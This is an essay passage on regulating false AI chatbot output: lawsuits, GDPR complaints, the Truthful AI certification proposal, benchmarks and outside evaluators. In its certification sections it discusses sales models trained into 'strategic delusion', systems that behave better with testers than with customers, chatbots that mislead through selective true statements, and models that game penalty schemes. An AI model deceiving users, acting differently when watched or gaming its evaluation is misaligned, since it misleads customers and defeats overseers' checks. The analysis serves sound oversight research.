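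An adviser cannot force Meta to change anything, and someone harmed by a model's errors may have good ideas about preventing them. But without a public record of what Starbuck recommended and what Meta did in response, outsiders cannot tell whether he made the models more accurate or more favourable to his politics.

The settlement also did nothing about other companies' models. According to Starbuck's later complaint, Google's AI made the same false claim about the Capitol four times that August.

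### The right to accurate personal data

Europeans can also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A person can complain to a regulator without paying a fee or showing that anyone else saw the false statement. Companies can't make such complaints, so the Munich publishers had to rely on other law.

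noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has used this route against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but that would have hidden accurate information too.

noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was about a much worse error. As Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recount, a Norwegian asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it made up a story that he had murdered his children. The story included real details, such as the name of his home town, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him.

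Such an error is hard to correct because a language model has no entry for each person that staff can edit. What it has learned about someone is spread across billions of numbers, which also affect its other answers. The model may have had almost no information about the man and produced a typical news story to fit the question, in which case the murder story was not stored anywhere.

Developers can let the model look people up on the web before it answers, which helps if the web has accurate information about them. They can also filter the model's output. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to print certain names, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The filter blocked the accusation, but it also blocked every true statement about Turley and anyone who shared his name.

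Regulators agree with noyb that the duty applies to chatbots. A joint taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that warning users about errors does not by itself satisfy the duty. Sweden's authority, according to Li, Yi and Chen, recommends measures such as looking up documents, requiring a minimum level of confidence and having people review answers. Enforcement is slower. Eleven months after noyb filed its first complaint, the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, was still handling it.

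### A proposed duty to tell the truth

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, proposes a duty that would apply even when no particular person has been harmed. They worry less about invented murders than about "careless speech", meaning confident answers that contain small errors, oversimplify or favour one school of thought. Few people notice such faults, which could gradually damage science, education and public debate.

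The three researchers found only a few duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly for particular professions or public institutions. The most promising precedent was a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be liable when its autocomplete suggested the word "fraud" beside a businessman's name, once he had told the company about the suggestion.

Under their proposal, providers of general-purpose models would have to minimise careless speech. They would have to align their models with "ground truth", the reference against which developers measure answers, and draw on varied and representative sources. Open, democratic processes would guide this work.

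Li, Yi and Chen share the concern about subtle errors but argue against making accuracy the centre of regulation. They describe a paradox: people trust a more accurate model more and check it less, so its remaining errors do more harm. They want models to express uncertainty and present a range of views. Their argument is a better objection to a simple accuracy target than to the proposed duty, which would also require varied sources. They do not claim that it justifies preferring a less accurate model, and it does not.

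The duty would also be hard to apply, because every short answer simplifies and a judge would have to decide how much simplification is careless. Where experts disagree, the judge would also need to know whose account to treat as true, which public consultation cannot settle. In the United States, a broad version of the duty would probably also conflict with the *Alvarez* decision.

### Cost, delay and falsehoods without a victim

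Walters sued on 5 June 2023, according to his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, and waited almost two years for a judgment. By then OpenAI had released several newer models. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms. Few people can afford to litigate against a defence of that size, and those who can tend to be companies and public figures.

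Injunctions are faster. Campact obtained its order seven weeks after Grok's post, and the Munich publishers obtained theirs less than four months after their first letter. Google had replied to that letter that it could not process complaints sent to that address. Moffatt's tribunal case shows that a small claim over a chatbot's answer can also be cheap, at least when the claimant has kept a screenshot and lost a definite sum.

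But these remedies are narrow. The Munich order forbids eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other. Google's AI could confuse two other companies without breaching the order.

A court can also treat a statement as false without investigating whether it is. Campact denied receiving government money, directly or indirectly. German law put the burden on xAI to support the damaging claim that it had, and xAI offered nothing, so the judges treated the claim as untrue without examining Campact's accounts. That is a fair way to settle a dispute between two parties, but a developer looking for reliable facts to train a model on would want to check the accounts.

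Many false answers never reach a judge. If a chatbot tells a million parents that vaccines cause autism, it hasn't defamed anyone or processed anyone's personal data inaccurately. A parent whose unvaccinated child caught measles might sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the decision not to vaccinate. An invented battle or a wrong unemployment figure would probably give nobody a legal claim.

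## The Truthful AI proposal: certify systems and judge complaints

Many false answers give nobody a legal claim. In 2021 Evans and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, proposed institutions that would judge what AI systems say even when nobody could prove harm. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on complaints about it afterwards.

### Negligent falsehoods

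The proposal would ban negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Judges wouldn't have to be certain that a statement is false, because often they can't be. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounds. A claim with a 60% chance of being true could count as negligent if the system presented it as settled.

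Evans and colleagues explain why they did not choose the more familiar tests of intent or harm. Legal tests often depend on whether a speaker intended to deceive, but it is unclear what an AI system intends. A test based on harm would require judges to trace the effects of each statement, and would miss people who never found out they had been deceived.

A test of honesty would require judges to identify a model's beliefs. It would also leave a loophole, which *Truthful AI* calls strategic delusion. If training rewards a sales model both for honesty and for praising a poor product, it may give the model the false belief that the product is good. The model could then pass an honesty test while misleading customers.

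Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that ignoring belief and intent makes it harder to distinguish random inventions from falsehoods that a system produces when it has something to gain. Suppose two shopping assistants each produce ten negligent falsehoods a day. One assistant's errors follow no pattern, while the other's all favour its owner's products. A simple count would rate them equally, although the second is probably more dangerous. Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might also cover motive, honesty and harm.

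### How the two judgements work

Evaluators first judge the ground truth, meaning whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false. They can use everything known about the subject, including facts that emerged later. They then judge negligence by asking what AI systems could have recognised when the statement was made. They disregard the abilities of the system that made the statement, because otherwise a company could excuse falsehoods by releasing a weak model.

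One way to judge negligence is to test how similar systems respond in the same situation. Suppose an AI selling hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. If most other sales systems would describe the hats more accurately, or say they don't know, the claim was negligent. But this method fails if every system in the industry has the same reason to exaggerate.

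The alternative is to score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. Evaluators give one score, and a panel of benchmark AI systems, trained to predict such scores, gives another. If both scores are below a set threshold, the statement is a negligent falsehood. The table below uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.3. Its first two rows are about the charity's closed helpline.

| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict |
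|---|---|---|---|
| "The helpline is open", an hour after it closed without notice | 0.01 | 0.95 | False but not negligent |
| "The helpline is open", a year later | 0.01 | 0.04 | Negligent falsehood |
| A correct warning about a drug, based on an obscure study | 0.92 | 0.20 | Acceptable |
| "Raising the minimum wage never costs jobs" | 0.15 | 0.20 | Negligent falsehood |
| "Minimum wages seem to cost few jobs, but many economists disagree" | 0.75 | 0.70 | Acceptable |

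The benchmark's score keeps a system from being blamed for errors it could not have avoided, and the evaluators' score keeps it from being blamed when its information is better than the benchmark's. A developer can't escape blame by withholding information that it should reasonably have given its model. As the benchmark systems improve, the same threshold becomes harder to meet.

Whoever trains the benchmark also has some control over its verdicts. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports that post-training changes whose claims AI fact-checkers accept. A benchmark that accepted official claims too readily could therefore fail to penalize a system for repeating an official error.

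Someone has to decide what a statement claims before anyone can score it. Evans and colleagues suggest giving this job to a separate group and weighting each possible meaning by the share of listeners who would understand it that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain" is true of height but not of volume. If 90% of listeners would think of height and the rest would think of volume, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Separating interpretation from scoring would avoid the problem in Singapore, where the minister who declares a statement false also decides what it means.

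### Certification and adjudication

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before release | After a complaint |
| What the body examines | The whole system | A statement, or the system that made it |
| What it needs | Full access to the system | Records of conversations and their context |
| Main practical difficulty | Test questions may not resemble real use | There may be a great many complaints |
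| How someone could abuse it | Approve only systems trained to hold certain views | Censor individual claims |

A certifier could measure how often a system states negligent falsehoods in ordinary use. Estimating a rate of one in 1,000 answers would take thousands of test questions, so software would have to do much of the marking. The certifier would also have to make sure that the company releases the same system it submitted and that the system doesn't behave better with testers than with customers.

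A simple average would let many half-truths outweigh a blatant lie. To prevent this, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring the severity of each statement as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where raising a gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. If a is 4, a statement with an accuracy of 0 counts as 1, while one with an accuracy of 0.75 counts as 1/256.

Certifiers could also look for a system's worst answers. No current method can guarantee that a system never states a negligent falsehood, but a certifier could require that it never lies to cover up an earlier mistake. The certifier would use software to ask follow-up questions after each error and check whether the system corrected itself.

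Adjudicators would see real conversations, including kinds of questions the certifier had not thought of. To keep costs down, software could handle most complaints by predicting what a full investigation would decide. Experts or juries would investigate the uncertain cases thoroughly and publish their reasons. A third kind of body could try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use and publicise the results, much as NewsGuard does.

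Certification could be voluntary or compulsory. A voluntary certificate works only if customers want certified systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes they will prefer honest, truthful and reliable models, so that competition pushes developers to build them. Evans and colleagues are less confident, because customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice, and a company that makes its model more truthful captures only part of the benefit to society. The researchers compare this with corruption, which persists in many countries although most customers would rather deal with clean companies.

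### The safeguards and the danger of capture

"Truthful AI" warns that the worst standards are ones that stop people from questioning accepted views and correcting mistakes. In its example, a government or party appoints sympathetic judges, who make some politically slanted rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the earlier judges approved. The bias could then persist long after the people who introduced it had left.

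*Truthful AI*'s main safeguard is to let an AI system contradict the evaluators on almost any subject, provided it expresses suitable doubt and acknowledges the prevailing view. If a standard forbids even a carefully worded statement of some opinion, the paper suggests treating that as a sign that the standard is going wrong.

Developers could present evidence in defence of a statement, and evaluators would give evidence more weight than precedent. Evaluators would publish detailed reasons in at least some cases. Many verdicts would be provisional, and evaluators would keep re-examining them even if nobody complained again. If a penalised statement turned out to be true, they would cancel the penalty where possible.

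These rules would have improved Facebook's handling of the claim that the coronavirus was man-made. A model could have discussed the possibility in March 2021 while noting that health agencies rejected it, and evaluators would have had to revisit the verdict without waiting for the president to order an investigation. Cancelling penalties would also have helped users whose accounts still had strikes after Facebook changed its rule.

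However, whoever controls the evaluators also controls the safeguards. A government that can appoint sympathetic judges can probably also stop them from publishing reasons or reopening old verdicts. Evans and colleagues therefore also propose several evaluating bodies, so that no single one decides what counts as true.

### Would certified systems win undeserved trust?

In forum debates after the paper, one critic feared that the proposal would make deception worse. Without standards, the critic argued, chatbots would say so many false things that people would learn not to trust them. But if prestigious bodies certified the chatbots, people would believe them even where the certifiers had enforced an official line.

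Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021), in *AMA on Truthful AI*, doubted that people would learn to distrust chatbots. A system that constantly makes wild claims isn't very useful, so developers have a reason to make it fairly reliable on ordinary subjects. The system can also win people over with a witty or personalised style, as human charlatans keep devoted followers. Cotton-Barratt and Evans thought some regulation was likely anyway if AI systems repeatedly deceived people in new ways, and they wanted its drafters to have better research to draw on. They did not yet recommend any particular regulation.

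They were largely right about trust. More than a billion people now use AI, even though most chatbots have no certificate of truthfulness. But a certificate could still mislead people. Someone who sees that a model is certified "truthful" may assume that it cannot manipulate them, although the certifier only checked its factual claims. Another critic proposed showing users examples of the worst manipulation that certification would still allow, which seems more useful than a general warning.

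### True, or officially accepted?

Evaluators can enforce only what they believe to be true. A critic in the debates imagined applying the proposal in the 16th century, when certified systems would have recommended leeches for fevers. Several evaluators would not have helped, because they would all have shared that belief. Jones and Bergen make a similar point about research on deception, where the accepted truth is always provisional and may reflect researchers' own biases.

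Allowing hedged dissent is only a partial answer. It keeps a minority view available for people to test, but models can still state the majority view with more confidence. A 16th-century model could have said that leeches probably don't cure fevers, although nearly every physician disagreed, while a model recommending leeches could have sounded certain. Many users would still have believed the recommendation.

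Hedging can mislead. If a chatbot gives detailed answers about medicine but claims to have no idea whether smoking causes cancer, users may conclude that the question is open. Evans and colleagues expect users to avoid systems that add too many caveats, but evaluators could also penalise false doubt. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models handle political texts, does this by comparing a model's confidence with the evidence in the documents it received. Judges answer only descriptive yes-or-no questions, and a separate rule turns their answers into a score. This leaves less room for a judge's politics to affect the score, although the politics of whoever writes the rule still could.

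### True statements that mislead

A system can deceive people without making a false statement. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that a home insurance policy covers floods. The insurer's chatbot could accurately list the storm damage the policy covers without correcting the mistake. A critic compared banning false statements to forbidding a strong chess program to give checkmate with its queen, since the program would still beat most people. If certification also made customers more trusting, a manipulative chatbot might do more harm than before.

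Evans and colleagues reply that users can ask follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. The customer could ask, "Would an independent reviewer think you had misled me?" If the answer is clearly yes, the chatbot can't say no without telling a negligent falsehood. This works only if the customer is suspicious enough to ask, and a chatbot that knows its customers well may be able to predict who won't. Certifiers could ask such questions routinely during testing, which would protect people who never think to ask.

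Critics also objected to basing penalties on how false a statement is rather than how much harm it does. In one critic's example, a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a large error and the same chance of making a small one. Both errors would do the same expected harm, because people are more likely to spot the large one, but the large one carries four times the penalty. Halving the probability of either error doubles the probability of the other.

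To minimise its penalties, the system should halve the risk of the large error and double the risk of the small one. The expected penalty falls from 4 + 1 = 5 units per 1,000 answers to 2 + 2 = 4. But the expected number of errors rises from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000, so expected harm increases by 25%. The numbers are artificial, but a real penalty scheme could have a similar effect. The case for accepting this is that judging harm is much slower and more expensive than judging truth, particularly when an error affects many people slightly.

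### More evaluators, more targets

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that having several evaluating bodies makes it more likely that someone captures at least one of them. How much this matters depends on how the system combines their verdicts. Suppose there are three bodies, each with an independent 20% chance of capture. There is about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one is captured, but only about a 10% chance that at least two are, so requiring a majority is safer than relying on one body. But if a company can choose its certifier, it needs only one compliant body, and if every body has to approve, a single captured one can block a truthful model. The chances would also not be independent if one government could pressure all three bodies.

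The researchers suggested decentralised systems as an alternative, such as Wikipedia and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Critics replied that many people accuse Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and that prediction markets work only for questions that events soon settle. Defenders answered that capture is a matter of degree, and that a biased body might misjudge a few political questions but still correctly judge most questions about science, engineering or a local doctor's qualifications.

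That defence is convincing for an encyclopedia but less so for a body whose verdicts developers use in training. A model that learns to satisfy biased judges on politics may become biased on other subjects too. Certifiers could test for this by checking whether a change meant to affect a model's answers on one subject also altered its answers on others.

### When models know more than their judges

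In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but that assumption is no longer safe. If judges can't assess a model's claim, they can penalise it, which could deprive people of true information, or accept it, which would let the model make false claims of this kind without penalty.

The problem is less serious where checking an answer is easier than finding it. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Judges can also wait to see whether a forecast comes true, or repeat a laboratory experiment. They have no comparable check on a model's explanation of why a war began or its prediction of what a new tax will do over 20 years.

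For such questions, the researchers suggest certifying the method used to train a model instead of its individual answers, or using trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. Both ideas depend on further research. A model that is truthful on questions people can check may not be truthful on the rest, and Friedl and colleagues' results imply that it may have learned to imitate its judges. Someone must also establish that the AI judges are trustworthy. Evans and colleagues say it would be extremely concerning if no method worked by the time it was needed.

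### Tests available in 2026

Nobody seems to have built the kind of adjudicator the paper describes. China's pre-release tests are a form of certification, but they hardly measure accuracy. Evans now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley whose 2025 papers are mainly about how training gives models unexpected and sometimes harmful traits.

Researchers have made more progress on benchmarks, which Evans had called for in *Truthful and honest AI*. An early benchmark asked questions that invite common misconceptions. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, a 2020 model, answered that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that people use 10% of their brains. Such a test measures truthfulness but not whether the model "knew" better. Ren and colleagues designed a later test to show that.

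Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

This rate differs from the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 out of 100 questions and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another knows 50 and guesses on 20% of the rest. The first gives six wrong answers and the second gives ten, although the first has three times the guessing rate. The rate is still relevant to negligence, because if some models decline nearly all the questions they would get wrong, other developers will find it harder to argue that their models could not have done the same. An evaluator would also need to check that the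 cautious models weren't declining questions they could have answered.

### Separating political viewpoint from poor reasoning

Trump's purchasing order requires both truth-seeking and neutrality but doesn't explain how to measure either. David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, propose separate scores in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. Viewpoint preference (VP) measures how far a model favours one side. Epistemic integrity (EI) measures how well it recalls facts, weighs evidence, represents other people's arguments and makes forecasts. They combine the two scores into a measure of ideological bias:

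ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a VP of 0.6 and an EI of 0.5 has a bias score of 0.3. If its EI rises to 0.9, the score falls to 0.06, even though the model favours the same side as much as before. The rationale is that a model may favour one side because the evidence does. But the score then depends heavily on whoever measures EI. A captured evaluator could give a partisan model a high EI and bring its bias score close to zero.

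Their "turnabout tests" are less vulnerable to this. Testers give a model the same piece of evidence twice and change only a political detail, such as the politics of its author or which side the result favours. A fair model should apply the same standard both times. Testers don't need to know which side is right, but a model could pass by being wrong about both sides in the same way.

Rozado reported that the project had tested 30 models by 2026. When the only political detail was who had written a piece of work, such as a proof, code or a CV, the models leaned slightly left on average, and more capable models leaned less. When the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked, the lean was larger and did not shrink in more capable models. Telling models to ignore political cues reduced the bias but did not remove it. The project has not yet run the same tests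 on people, so it is unclear whether the models are more or less biased than human judges.

MIT News' *Some language reward models exhibit political bias* describes 2024 research on reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training. The reward models leaned left even when researchers had trained them only on data meant to distinguish truth from falsehood. Accurate training data may therefore not prevent political slant, and a certifier that checked only the data's accuracy could miss it.

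### Outside evaluators and their terms

Rozado and Tetlock sought between $50,000 and $150,000 through the funding site Manifund and received a grant from ACX Grants, a small philanthropic programme. Like Artificial Analysis, they can test public models and publish the results without the developers' permission, but they can't see how a company trained its model. Some other evaluators get more access by working with the companies, on terms the companies have agreed to.

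OpenAI, for example, has let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examine some of its models before release. A company can stop inviting an evaluator, so the evaluator has a reason not to antagonise the company.

Any such agreement has to settle who can publish the results and who can redact them. A company may reasonably remove trade secrets from a report, but a broad right to redact or delay could let it hide an embarrassing result.

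Who pays the evaluator also matters. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that depended on a company's fees would have the same reason to be cautious as the fact-checkers Facebook paid.

METR and Apollo mainly study dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour, and do not seem to check the facts in chatbots' everyday answers. Some of their work concerns honesty, since a model that hides its actions from its developer may also mislead users.
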